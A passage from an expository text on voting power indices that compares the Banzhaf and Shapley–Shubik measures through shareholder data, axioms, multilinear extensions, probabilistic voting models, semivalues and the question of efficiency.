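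I think the defence works for only some uses of the measure. Luxembourg was a null player in the old Council of Ministers because of the weights and the quota alone, so no evidence about how ministers voted could change that. The claim that A has three times B's power in [3; 2, 1, 1] depends on assuming even odds of a yes vote, since the ratio was eleven to one when everyone said yes nine times in ten. Even odds can still serve as a convention for comparing members of one body. The square-root rule needs more than a convention because it compares citizens of countries of different sizes, and that comparison depends entirely on how often large and small electorates come close to a tie. Voting rules do not determine how often that happens, and the elections that Gelman and colleagues examined contradict the coin-toss answer. Their data come from mass electorates, though, so they do not show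 whether ministers or supervisors vote independently of one another.

### Large shareholders

Testing the measure on a council or a company is harder, because power is hard to observe directly. In 1959 the political scientist William Riker used the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to a voting rule, to study deputies who changed parties in the French National Assembly. He found no sign that they gained power by moving. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), studied companies, where financiers have long had views about how large a shareholding gives control.

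He collected every holding above 0.25% of the votes in 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986, leaving out companies with a majority owner. He used two standards for real power. Berle and Means, who had studied American corporations in 1932, put the threshold for working control at about 20% of the votes, and the London Stock Exchange defined a controlling shareholder as one with 30%. A good index should therefore almost always be close to 1 for a largest shareholder with more than 30%, and often for one with 20% to 30%. It should be lower when a rival holds a similar block.

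Since the records omitted the smallest holdings, Leech computed each index twice, once with the missing shares in as few hands as possible and once with them spread among infinitely many holders. The figures below are for the largest shareholder and use the first assumption. The Banzhaf figures are shares of the total, so both indices add up to 1 across all shareholders.

| Company | Largest holding | Second holding | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
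|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The Banzhaf index distinguishes sharply between Sun Life, where the largest owner faces many dispersed shareholders, and Liberty, where a second owner has an equal holding. The Shapley–Shubik index hardly distinguishes them. In the 19 companies whose largest holding exceeded 40%, the Banzhaf index was above 0.95 in 18. The exception, M&G Group, had a second owner with 32%. The Shapley–Shubik index rose above 0.9 in only three or four of the 19. Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index should be rejected for this purpose, but found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

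Leech's comparison supports the measure, but less strongly than it first appears. He tested it against the judgment of financiers rather than a record of who got their way because, as he explains, powerful shareholders settle most matters before the meeting. The Banzhaf figure for Sun Life is so high because the measure assumes that hundreds of small shareholders vote at random, so their votes nearly cancel out and a 22% holding can decide the result. Gelman and colleagues did not find this kind of cancelling among citizens. Berle and Means expected control instead because a large owner can collect proxies from the scattered ones, in which case the small shareholders are following somebody. If they followed the management against the largest owner, 22% would often lose.

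### Two proposals from 2026

Supermajorities cause a separate problem for the coin-toss model, because voters who toss coins rarely produce one. De Raaij and colleagues encountered this problem when Ontario County, New York, commissioned one of them to compute weights for its 21 supervisors. For votes that need three quarters of the total, the best weights gave the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, 26.5% of the votes. Victor's share of Banzhaf power then matched its share of the population, but with more than a quarter of the votes it could block such a motion alone. They found the same kind of unwarranted veto in seven of the 16 New York counties when they computed weights for a three-quarters quota. Leech had estimated that the United States would need 67.5% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund for its power to reach 17.5% under the 85% rule.

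One proposal is to let each member vote yes with a probability equal to the quota as a share of all votes, so that close votes become common again. When there are many members and none is large, power then provably becomes proportional to weight. But power no longer depends only on which coalitions win. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the quota is 75% of the votes, so B and C each vote yes with probability 0.75 and A is decisive with probability 0.94. In [51; 50, 49, 1], which has the same winning coalitions, the quota is 51% and A is decisive with probability 0.76. The two rules produce the same result from every possible pattern of votes, so it is hard to see how A could have more influence under one of them.

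The other proposal drops the assumption that members vote independently. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, give every coalition a cohesion score, which might reflect how close its parties are on a left–right scale. The probability of a coalition is proportional to its score, or to the score raised to some power. A player's value is the probability that the player is decisive when coalitions containing the player form with these probabilities. If all scores are equal, the result is the ordinary Banzhaf measure.

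Suppose that A and B refuse to vote with C, so that any coalition of C with anyone else scores 0 and every other coalition scores 1. A is then equally likely to be alone or with B, and is decisive only with B, so A's value falls from 3/4 to 1/2. B's rises from 1/4 to 1/2 by the same reasoning, and C's falls to 0. B is now as powerful as A, because A has lost its alternative partner. This is a sensible account of a parliament whose parties shun one party, and Pitz and Ferraz apply it to such boycotts in the German Bundestag and the French National Assembly. But somebody has to supply the scores, and the values change as soon as A and B begin to deal with C, although the voting rule stays the same. A court that used these values to judge a constitution would therefore also be judging the parties' current quarrels.

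## How the Banzhaf and Shapley values weight coalitions

For Sun Life's largest shareholder, who held 22.2% of the votes, Leech calculated a Banzhaf share of 0.98 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.28. The figures differ because the two indices weight the same swings differently, depending on how many players are already in the coalition.

The same difference exists in every surplus game. Both values average a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions S of the other players. With n players, the Banzhaf value of player i is

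β(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / 2^(n−1)

and the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where s is the number of players in S and 0! counts as 1. Each sum runs over all 2^(n−1) coalitions that leave out i. In a simple game, β(i) is the Banzhaf measure and φ(i) is the Shapley–Shubik index.

In the workshop with two workers, the owner's marginal contributions are 0, 50, 50 and 100, so the owner's Banzhaf value is 200/4 = 50. With three players, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The owner's Shapley value is therefore (50 + 50)/6 + 100/3 = 50. Each worker gets 25 under both values. The two values agree in this game but differ in others, such as the voting game [3; 2, 1, 1].

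### Joining orders

The factorials in the Shapley formula count the orders in which players can arrive. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the value they add to the coalition already present. The members of S can arrive first in s! orders, then i arrives, and the remaining n − s − 1 players can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. Dividing the product s!(n − s − 1)! by the total number of orders, n!, gives the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average value they add on arrival.

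In a simple game, exactly one player in each order turns the growing coalition into a winning one. This player is the pivot. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] has six orders:

| Order of joining | Pivot |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is the pivot in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their Banzhaf measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

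Real committees rarely vote like this, as Shapley and Shubik acknowledged. In a passage that Straffin's *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes, they suggested reading the order as a ranking by support for the bill, with "the most enthusiastic members" first. Napel explains that the pivot matters under this reading because it is the least enthusiastic member whose support the bill still needs, and so the one to win over with concessions on the bill's details. The Banzhaf measure has no such interpretation, because it assumes a finished proposal that members can only accept or reject.

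A player in a random order is equally likely to arrive first, second or last, so the number of players already present is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. The Shapley value therefore gives every coalition size the same total weight, 1/n, and divides it equally among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so a size with more coalitions gets more weight in total. With ten players, the other nine can form 512 coalitions:

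| Size of coalition | Coalitions of each size | Banzhaf, each coalition | Banzhaf, whole size | Shapley, each coalition | Shapley, whole size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 1 | 1/512 | 0.002 | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| 1 or 8 | 9 | 1/512 | 0.018 | 1/90 | 0.1 |
| 2 or 7 | 36 | 1/512 | 0.070 | 1/360 | 0.1 |
| 3 or 6 | 84 | 1/512 | 0.164 | 1/840 | 0.1 |
| 4 or 5 | 126 | 1/512 | 0.246 | 1/1260 | 0.1 |

In a ten-player game, a player's contributions when acting alone and when joining all nine others together carry a fifth of the weight in the Shapley value and less than half a percent in the Banzhaf value. Contributions to coalitions of three to six other players carry 82% of the Banzhaf weight and 40% of the Shapley weight. The difference grows with the number of players, since most coalitions in a large group contain about half of its members.

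### Four axioms and the unanimity games

In 1953 Shapley derived his value from axioms, requirements that a reasonable value should meet. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, lists them as follows, with additivity in a slightly stronger form:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the coalition of all players.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them have equal values.
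- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has value 0.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's value in the new game is the sum of the player's values in the two old ones.

Shapley proved that only one value meets all four conditions. The proof uses unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a given set T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players and get 0. The t players in T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and by efficiency these amounts add up to 1. Each member of T therefore gets 1/t. Every other game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number, so additivity determines the value of every game.

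The Banzhaf value satisfies every axiom on this list except efficiency. In a unanimity game, a member of T adds 1 only to coalitions that contain the other t − 1 members. One in every 2^(t−1) coalitions does, so each member's Banzhaf value is 1/2^(t−1).

| Members of T | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
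| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

The two values agree on unanimity games with one or two indispensable players, and on sums of such games. They therefore agreed about the workshop, which is 50 times the sum of two unanimity games, each pairing the owner with one worker. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] is the unanimity game of AB plus that of AC minus that of ABC. Without the subtraction, the coalition of all three would be worth 2. A's Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and its Banzhaf value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. B's Shapley value is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and its Banzhaf value is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The two values differ here only because the unanimity game of ABC gives each player a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

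Additivity is awkward for voting because the sum of two voting rules can give a coalition a worth of 2, which no voting rule allows. Napel describes the usual replacement, the transfer property. Any two rules can be combined into two new ones, one that passes a proposal if both old rules pass it and another that passes it if at least one does. The transfer property requires the sum of a player's power under the two old rules to equal the sum under the two new ones. For example, if the old rules are "A and B must agree" and "A and C must agree", the new ones are "all three must agree" and [3; 2, 1, 1], which is the same subtraction as in the last paragraph. Both indices have the transfer property.

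Feys measures how much of a value's departure from the Shapley value is a move towards giving every player the same amount, adding up the gaps between values over all the unanimity games. With four players, this share is 99.6% for the solidarity value, which is designed to be gentler on weak players, but only about 1% for the Banzhaf value. We therefore can't regard the Banzhaf value as a more egalitarian version of the Shapley value. The Banzhaf share rises towards one half as the number of players grows. These percentages depend on counting all unanimity games equally, which is mathematically convenient but doesn't reflect the games people play.

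### The slope at the middle and the average slope

The two values have a common geometric form. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, replaced the question of whether each player joins with the probability that the player joins. If player j joins with probability x_j, independently of the others, the expected worth of the resulting coalition is

f(x_1, ..., x_n) = Σ [Π x_j for j in S] × [Π (1 − x_j) for j not in S] × v(S),

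where the sum runs over all coalitions S. This function is the multilinear extension of the game. If every probability is 0 or 1, it simply gives the worth of the coalition of players with probability 1. It is also linear in each probability separately, so its slope in the direction of x_i is the expected worth with i certainly in, minus the expected worth with i certainly out. The slope is therefore i's expected marginal contribution.

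For [3; 2, 1, 1], let a, b and c be the three players' probabilities. The coalition wins if A joins and at least one of B and C joins, so

f = a(b + c − bc) = ab + ac − abc,

with one term for each of the three unanimity games. The slope in A's direction is b + c − bc, and in B's direction it is a − ac. If everyone joins with the same probability p, the slopes are 2p − p² for A and p − p² for B. At p = 0.9 they are 0.99 and 0.09, the figures for committee members who each say yes nine times in ten.

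Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf value is the slope at the centre of the cube, where every probability is 1/2. In the example, A's slope there is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 and B's is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The Shapley value is the average slope along the diagonal of the cube, as p runs from 0 to 1. Since p averages 1/2 and p² averages 1/3, A's average slope is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and B's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. In a unanimity game of t players, each player's slope at p is p^(t−1), which equals 1/2^(t−1) at the centre and averages 1/t along the diagonal.

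### Independent voters and voters with a common probability

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin interpreted the two slopes in terms of voters. *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* (Leech 1989) describes his interpretation. Each voter says yes with some probability, which changes from one proposal to the next. Under Straffin's *independence* assumption, each voter's probability is a separate random draw, with all numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely, and a voter's chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf measure. Under his *homogeneity* assumption, one such draw sets the same probability for all voters, and a voter's chance of being decisive is the Shapley–Shubik index.

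In [3; 2, 1, 1], if B and C vote yes with the same unknown probability, their votes tend to agree, because a yes from one suggests that the probability is high. They both vote yes a third of the time and both vote no a third of the time, and only B or only C votes yes a sixth of the time each. A is decisive unless both vote no, so A's chance of being decisive is 2/3, compared with 3/4 under independence.

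The same reasoning explains the figures for Sun Life. If the other shareholders, who hold 77.8% of the votes, are all very small, the largest shareholder is decisive when their yes votes make up between 27.8% and 50% of the total. If they vote independently at even odds, their yes votes come to about 38.9%, in the middle of this range, so the Banzhaf figure is high. If they instead share one unknown probability of voting yes, their yes votes are equally likely to come to anything from 0 to 77.8%. The range is 22.2 points wide, so the chance that the largest shareholder is decisive is 22.2/77.8, or about 0.285, close to Leech's 0.28.

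Leech showed that Straffin's independence assumption is stronger than necessary. The voters' probabilities can come from any distributions, which may differ between voters, as long as the draws are independent and each distribution has mean 1/2. Each voter then votes yes half the time on average, independently of the others, so all coalitions are equally likely. A committee in which some members have strong views on every proposal and others are usually undecided still fits the Banzhaf measure if, over many proposals, each member is as likely to favour one as to oppose it. The Shapley–Shubik index requires the voters' common probability to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which Leech considered a stronger assumption.

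That comparison leaves out how strong an assumption independence is. The American and European elections that Gelman and colleagues examined hardly became closer as electorates grew, which a common probability explains better than separate coin tosses do. But the homogeneity assumption is also unrealistic for elections, since it makes a 95% landslide as likely as a near tie. Leech recommends the Shapley–Shubik index for voters with a common set of values and the Banzhaf index for voters who act independently, and many real bodies fall between these two cases.

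Napel gives another interpretation of the Shapley–Shubik index, for committees that choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, instead of voting yes or no. In this model, each member has an ideal point, drawn independently from the same distribution. Under weighted majority voting, the only proposal that no other can defeat is the ideal point of the member in the middle, counting by votes. Each member's chance of being in the middle is its Shapley–Shubik index. If citizens of the same country also tend to have similar views, the model implies that delegates to a council of countries should have Shapley–Shubik indices in proportion to their countries' populations, rather than Banzhaf measures in proportion to the square roots of those populations.

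Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, loosened the assumptions behind the Shapley value in a different way. The original interpretation was criticized early on because every voter in it eventually says yes. Kurz and Napel instead let each voter vote yes or no, in random order. The pivot is the voter whose vote settles the result, whichever way it goes. They proved that a voter's chance of being the pivot equals the Shapley–Shubik index in every game if and only if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a particular set of yes-voters depends only on its size.

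The Shapley–Shubik index also fits the voting model behind the Banzhaf measure, because independent coin tosses are exchangeable. In [3; 2, 1, 1], for example, suppose the official calls the voters in random order. If A is called first, A settles the result only by voting no, which has probability 1/2. If A is second, A settles it unless the earlier voter voted no and A votes yes, so the probability is 3/4. If A is last, A settles it unless B and C have both voted no, which again gives 3/4. The average is 2/3, which is A's Shapley–Shubik index.

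So the model of random voting does not by itself favour the Banzhaf measure. Both indices can be based on the same random votes, but the Banzhaf measure counts decisive voters and the Shapley value counts pivots. Several voters can be decisive in the same vote, whatever the order, while a roll call always has exactly one pivot, who depends on the order of the calls. When members vote simultaneously, the order is imaginary, and I find it hard to see why influence over the result should depend on it. The order is real when members declare their positions one after another and a bill's sponsors bargain for the last few votes.

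### All the semivalues

The Banzhaf value satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except efficiency. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) studied the values that become possible when efficiency is dropped. They remarked that efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division, but they were interested in values that describe a player's prospects in a role. They called a value a *semivalue* if it is linear, does not depend on the players' names, and never gives anyone a negative amount when adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. If each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition they join, a semivalue must also give each player that amount.

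With a fixed number of players, the semivalues are the averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size, are never negative and add up to 1 over all coalitions. A semivalue also has to work for every number of players, which restricts the weights further, because adding a null player should not change the other players' values. Each coalition S corresponds to two coalitions in the larger game, S with the null player and S without, so the weight of S must equal the sum of their weights. Going from three players to four, the Banzhaf weights satisfy 1/4 = 1/8 + 1/8, and the Shapley weight of the empty coalition satisfies 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/12.

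Dubey and colleagues proved that the weights of every semivalue have the form

p(s) = ∫ t^s (1 − t)^(n−s−1) dξ(t),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and ξ is a probability distribution on that interval. Every distribution gives a semivalue, and different distributions give different semivalues. In words, we draw a probability t from ξ, let every other player join independently with probability t, and take the player's expected marginal contribution.

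If ξ is uniform on [0, 1], the semivalue is the Shapley value, and the procedure is Straffin's homogeneity assumption. If ξ puts all its weight on t = 1/2, the semivalue is the Banzhaf value. If all the weight is on t = 0, each player gets what they are worth alone, and if it is all on t = 1, each player gets what they add to the coalition of everyone else. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose amounts always sum to the worth of the coalition of all players.

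The theorem also qualifies Leech's claim that the Shapley–Shubik index requires an even spread. The claim holds if the index has to be right for voting bodies of every size, but for a single committee of three, any distribution in which t averages 1/2 and t² averages 1/3 is enough.

### When the two values rank players differently

In [3; 2, 1, 1] the two values give different numbers but the same ranking. Napel notes that the rankings agree in every weighted voting game. A player with more votes can replace a player with fewer in any coalition without turning a win into a loss, so the heavier player never gets a lower value, whatever weights we put on the coalitions. Freixas (2010) gives a more general condition in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*. The two values rank all the players alike if, for every pair of players, one player's total marginal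 contribution is at least as large as the other's at every coalition size.

Here is a four-player game that fails this condition. The coalitions 23, 24, 123, 124 and 234 are worth 2, the coalitions 134 and 1234 are worth 5, and all others are worth 0. Adding up the marginal contributions of players 1 and 2 by the size of the coalition they join gives

| Size of coalition joined | Player 1, total | Player 2, total | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
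|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Player 1's Banzhaf value is 8/8 = 1 and player 2's is 10/8 = 5/4. Their Shapley values are 5/12 + 3/4 = 7/6 and 10/12 = 5/6, which reverses their order. Players 3 and 4 each have 3/2 under both values. Player 2 contributes more in total, but only to coalitions of one or two players. Player 1 contributes 3 to the coalition of all the others, and the Shapley value gives this contribution three times the weight it gives to each of player 2's.

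*Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* (Merlin, Valognes and Pai, 2004) gives a formula for the gap between two players' values under any semivalue. Coalitions that contain both players or neither cancel out, so the gap is a weighted sum of the worth of each coalition with the first player but not the second, minus its worth with the second in place of the first. In our game, players 1 and 2 are worth the same alone. With either 3 or 4 as the only partner, the coalition is worth 0 with player 1 and 2 with player 2, so the two differences total −4. With both partners, the difference is 5 − 2 = 3. The Banzhaf value weights the differences for all three coalition sizes by 1/4, so the gap is (−4 + 3)/4 = −1/4. The Shapley value weights them by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, from smallest to largest, so the gap is −4/6 + 3/3 = 1/3.

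The multilinear extension gives the same result. If players 3 and 4 each join with probability p, player 1's lead over player 2 is −4p(1 − p) + 3p² = p(7p − 4). Player 2 is ahead when p is between 0 and 4/7, including at p = 1/2. Player 1 is ahead above 4/7, and the lead grows to 3 at p = 1, which is enough to put player 1 ahead on average over p from 0 to 1.

No such reversal is possible with three players. When we compare two of them, the third is either in the coalition or out of it, and both values give each case a weight of 1/2. For A and B in [3; 2, 1, 1], v(A) − v(B) = 0 and v(AC) − v(BC) = 1, so the difference is 1/2 under both the Banzhaf value (3/4 − 1/4) and the Shapley value (2/3 − 1/6). Along the diagonal, the difference between two players is linear in p, so its average, which gives the Shapley difference, equals its value at p = 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf difference. We can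 therefore always turn three players' Banzhaf values into their Shapley values by adding the same number to each, here −1/12.

Merlin and colleagues report that for any two rankings of four or more players, some game has one as its Shapley ranking and the other as its Banzhaf ranking. The two rankings also differ under a serious proposal for amending the Canadian constitution, made at a conference in Victoria in 1971. As Merlin and colleagues describe it, an amendment needed the consent of Ontario, Quebec and two of the four Atlantic provinces. It also needed either British Columbia and one of the three prairie provinces, or all three prairie provinces. The argument about replacing a lighter player with a heavier one doesn't apply to this rule because it combines three separate requirements.

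With ten provinces, the ten-player table above gives the weights. Each Atlantic province has 24 swings out of 512, and each prairie province has 22:

| Provinces already in favour | Atlantic province's swings | Prairie province's swings | Shapley weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 1/1260 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 1/840 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 1/360 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/90 |

The Banzhaf measure is 0.047 for an Atlantic province and 0.043 for a prairie province, but the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.030 for the first and 0.042 for the second. A prairie province has one swing in which it joins eight others, and that swing contributes 0.011 to its Shapley–Shubik index, more than a quarter of the total. Prince Edward Island, with 0.5% of the population, thus had slightly more power than Alberta, with 9%, if each province decided independently, and considerably less if shared opinion influenced them all.

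## Why Banzhaf values do not add up to the surplus

Every order of joining has exactly one pivot, so the players' Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1 under any voting rule. The number of decisive players in a vote is not fixed like this. It can be zero, one or more, as the eight possible votes in [3; 2, 1, 1] show:

| Yes votes | Result | Decisive players | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | fails | none | 0 |
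| A | fails | B, C | 2 |
| B | fails | A | 1 |
| C | fails | A | 1 |
| B and C | fails | A | 1 |
| A and B | passes | A, B | 2 |
| A and C | passes | A, C | 2 |
| A, B and C | passes | A | 1 |

If all three players vote by tossing a coin, the average number of decisive players is 10/8 = 5/4, which is also the sum of their Banzhaf measures, 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4. Cerf (2024) shows in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* that the two numbers agree under every voting rule. A player's measure is the chance of being decisive, and adding up those chances gives the average number of decisive players. In the UN Security Council, leaving abstentions aside, the measures add up to 0.31, so if members voted at random, at least two votes out of three would have no decisive member.

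Some critics took the overlap for a counting error. The political scientist Michael Laver complained in 1978 that when several parties can each destroy a winning coalition, the Banzhaf index gives each a full point, although they ought to share the profits. Barry made much the same complaint two years later. Ron Johnston, the geographer whom Laver was criticizing, responded by splitting each coalition's point equally among the members who could destroy it. In [3; 2, 1, 1] this gives A half a point for AB, half for AC and a whole point for ABC, while B and C get half a point each. The shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which happen to be the Shapley–Shubik indices.

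Felsenthal and Machover attribute Laver's objection to an old confusion of influence with money. The objection would be sound if the index divided money, but one voter's ability to defeat a motion does not use up any of another's.

### The total for any game

A coalition T contributes its worth to the Banzhaf values of all the players. For each of its |T| members it is the coalition that the member has just joined, so its worth counts with a plus sign. For each of the n − |T| outsiders it is the coalition that the outsider has yet to join, so its worth counts with a minus sign. The net count is |T| − (n − |T|) = 2|T| − n, and the total is

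Σ β(i) = [1 / 2^(n−1)] × Σ (2|T| − n) v(T),

where the second sum runs over all coalitions T. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the winning coalitions AB and AC count once each and ABC counts three times, so the total is 5/4 again. In the workshop the total is (50 + 50 + 3 × 100)/4 = 100, which is exactly what the three people earn together.

The workshop's Banzhaf values add up to the surplus only by luck. The total of the Banzhaf values includes the worth of the coalition of everyone, which is the money to be divided, multiplied by n/2^(n−1). That multiplier is 3/4 with three players and about 0.02 with ten. If ten partners can earn an extra 100 when all of them cooperate, and every smaller group earns what it did before, their Banzhaf values rise by less than 2 in all. The total also depends on the worths of groups that nobody intends to form, and it falls when a group with fewer than half the players can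 earn more. If A in a three-player game can earn an extra 40 alone, A's value rises by 10, but B's and C's fall by 10 each.

The members' Banzhaf measures can add up to much less or much more than 1, depending on the voting rule. Under unanimity, only the coalition of everyone wins, so the total is n/2^(n−1), the lowest possible. Simple majority gives the highest total. Under that rule, with an odd number of members, each member's measure is about √(2/(πn)), so the total is about √(2n/π).

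| Members | Total under unanimity | Total under simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 2.19 |
| 15 | 0.0009 | 3.14 |
| 101 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8.04 |

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of notes on functions whose inputs and output take two values, gives a formula that explains why simple majority produces the largest total. Under any monotonic rule, the voters' Banzhaf measures add up to the average number of voters who agree with the result minus the average number who disagree. This follows from Penrose's identity, since a voter's measure is the chance of being on the winning side minus the chance of being on the losing side. Under simple majority the larger side always wins, so no rule can have a larger total. With 101 voters who each decide by coin toss, the larger side outnumbers the smaller by 8.04 on average, so an average of 8.04 voters are decisive.

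### Three partners and 100

The mismatch becomes a practical problem when Banzhaf values are used to divide money. Suppose three partners can earn 100 by working together, and any smaller group earns nothing. Each partner adds 100 to one of the four coalitions the other two can form, counting the empty one, so each has a Banzhaf value of 25. If each partner receives that amount, they collect 75 in total and leave 25 undivided, although nobody else has a claim to it.

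Now suppose that any two of them can earn the 100 and the third adds nothing. Each partner adds 100 to two of the four coalitions the others can form, those with one member, so each has a value of 50. The three values add up to 150, but there is only 100 to divide. If instead a coalition earns the 100 only when it wins under [3; 2, 1, 1], the values are 75, 25 and 25, which add up to 125. The Shapley value gives each partner 33⅓ in the first two cases, and 66⅔, 16⅔ and 16⅔ in the third.

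The shortfall under unanimity follows from a principle that looks reasonable on its own. *Necessary players and values* (2024) proposes that a player without whom every coalition is worth nothing should get the average worth of the coalitions that contain that player. Each of the three indispensable partners belongs to four coalitions, one worth 100 and three worth 0, so the average is 25. The principle conflicts with efficiency as soon as a game has more than two players, because only the full coalition succeeds under unanimity, and it makes up a smaller fraction of the coalitions in the average as the number of partners grows.

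This loss accounts for the whole discrepancy, because every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. In a unanimity game with t indispensable players, the Banzhaf total is t/2^(t−1), and Feys calls its difference from 1 the value's efficiency defect. The defect is zero for one or two players, 25% for three, 50% for four and 98% for ten. When a unanimity game has a negative weight, its defect becomes an excess. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] subtracts one three-player unanimity game, so its total is 25% too high. The majority game subtracts two, so its total is 50% too high.

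In two-player games, the Banzhaf values always add up to the surplus. Each player's value is the average of what the player can earn alone and what the player adds by joining the other, which is also the Shapley value. If one person can earn 20 alone, another 40, and both together 100, their Banzhaf values are (20 + 60)/2 = 40 and (40 + 80)/2 = 60. People who learn about the Banzhaf value from two-player examples could easily mistake it for a rule for dividing the surplus.

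### Which weights always add up

Both values average marginal contributions, so we can ask which weights would make the total right in every surplus game. Let p(s) be the weight that a value gives to each coalition of s other players. Raise the worth of one coalition T, with t members, by 1 and leave every other worth as it is. Each member of T gains p(t−1) and each outsider loses p(t). If T is the coalition of everyone, there is 1 more to divide, so the n gains must add up to 1. If T is any smaller coalition, there is nothing more to divide, so the gains and losses must cancel:

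n × p(n−1) = 1

t × p(t−1) = (n − t) × p(t), for every t from 1 to n − 1.

These equations determine every weight. The first gives p(n−1) = 1/n. The second, with t = n − 1, then gives p(n−2), and repeating it for smaller t gives the rest, down to p(0). With three players, p(2) = 1/3, p(1) = (1/2) × (1/3) = 1/6, and p(0) = 2 × (1/6) = 1/3. In general, p(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight. The derivation does not assume that players join in a random order. It assumes only that each player's value is an average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size, and that the values always add up to the surplus.

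The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so the gains and losses cancel only when T contains exactly half of the players.

The multilinear extension leads to the same conclusion. Let F(p) be its value when every player joins with probability p. The slope of F at p is the sum of the extension's slopes with respect to each player's probability of joining. For a voting rule this is the Margulis–Russo formula, which Cerf derives: the probability that a proposal passes rises with p at a rate equal to the expected number of decisive voters. For [3; 2, 1, 1], F(p) = 2p² − p³, and its slope is 4p − 3p². The Banzhaf total is the slope at p = 1/2, which is 5/4. The Shapley total is the average slope between p = 0 and p = 1, which equals F(1) − F(0) = v(N).

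### Weber's argument from consistent beliefs

Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, took the fact that Banzhaf values do not add up to the surplus as a sign of a deeper fault in the Banzhaf value, even as a measure of voting power. He started with a single player who rates the roles that different voting rules offer. The ratings lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for a dictator and 0 for a null player. Each rating is the sum of fixed amounts for the winning and losing coalitions that include the player. Weber proved that every such rating is a weighted average of the player's marginal contributions, with weights that, like probabilities, are never negative and add up to 1.

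Weber next supposed that coalitions grow by inviting new members one at a time. Some coalition eventually invites the player, and the weight on a coalition is the probability the player assigns to it being the one that does. The player's value is then the player's own estimate of the chance of being the pivot.

Weber then compared the beliefs of different players. If they are all describing the same process, their beliefs must be consistent, and the Banzhaf beliefs are not. With three players, the Banzhaf weights imply that each expects to join first with probability 1/4, second with probability 1/2 and last with probability 1/4. Exactly one player joins second, so their probabilities of joining second should add up to 1, but they add up to 3/2. Weber compared this to placing the players at random points on a line and having each one believe it is in the middle, a viewpoint he called "highly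 idiosyncratic".

The equations for the weights express the same requirement. The left side, t × p(t−1), is the chance that the growing coalition is at some stage exactly T, since one of the t members must have joined last. The right side, (n − t) × p(t), is the chance that the coalition reaches T and one of the outsiders then joins. The two must be equal if the coalition keeps growing until everybody has joined.

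Weber concluded that only the Shapley value rests on consistent expectations. His theorem, which he credits to an earlier paper by Pradeep Dubey, is that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose total is 1 under every voting rule. A semivalue draws the joining probability t from some distribution, so its total is an average slope of F. Any distribution other than the uniform one gives extra weight to the region around some point x. In a very large body that passes a proposal when more than a fraction x of its members agree, almost all of F's rise occurs near x, so the total exceeds 1. For the Banzhaf value, x is 1/2, so the total exceeds 1 in a large body that decides by simple majority.

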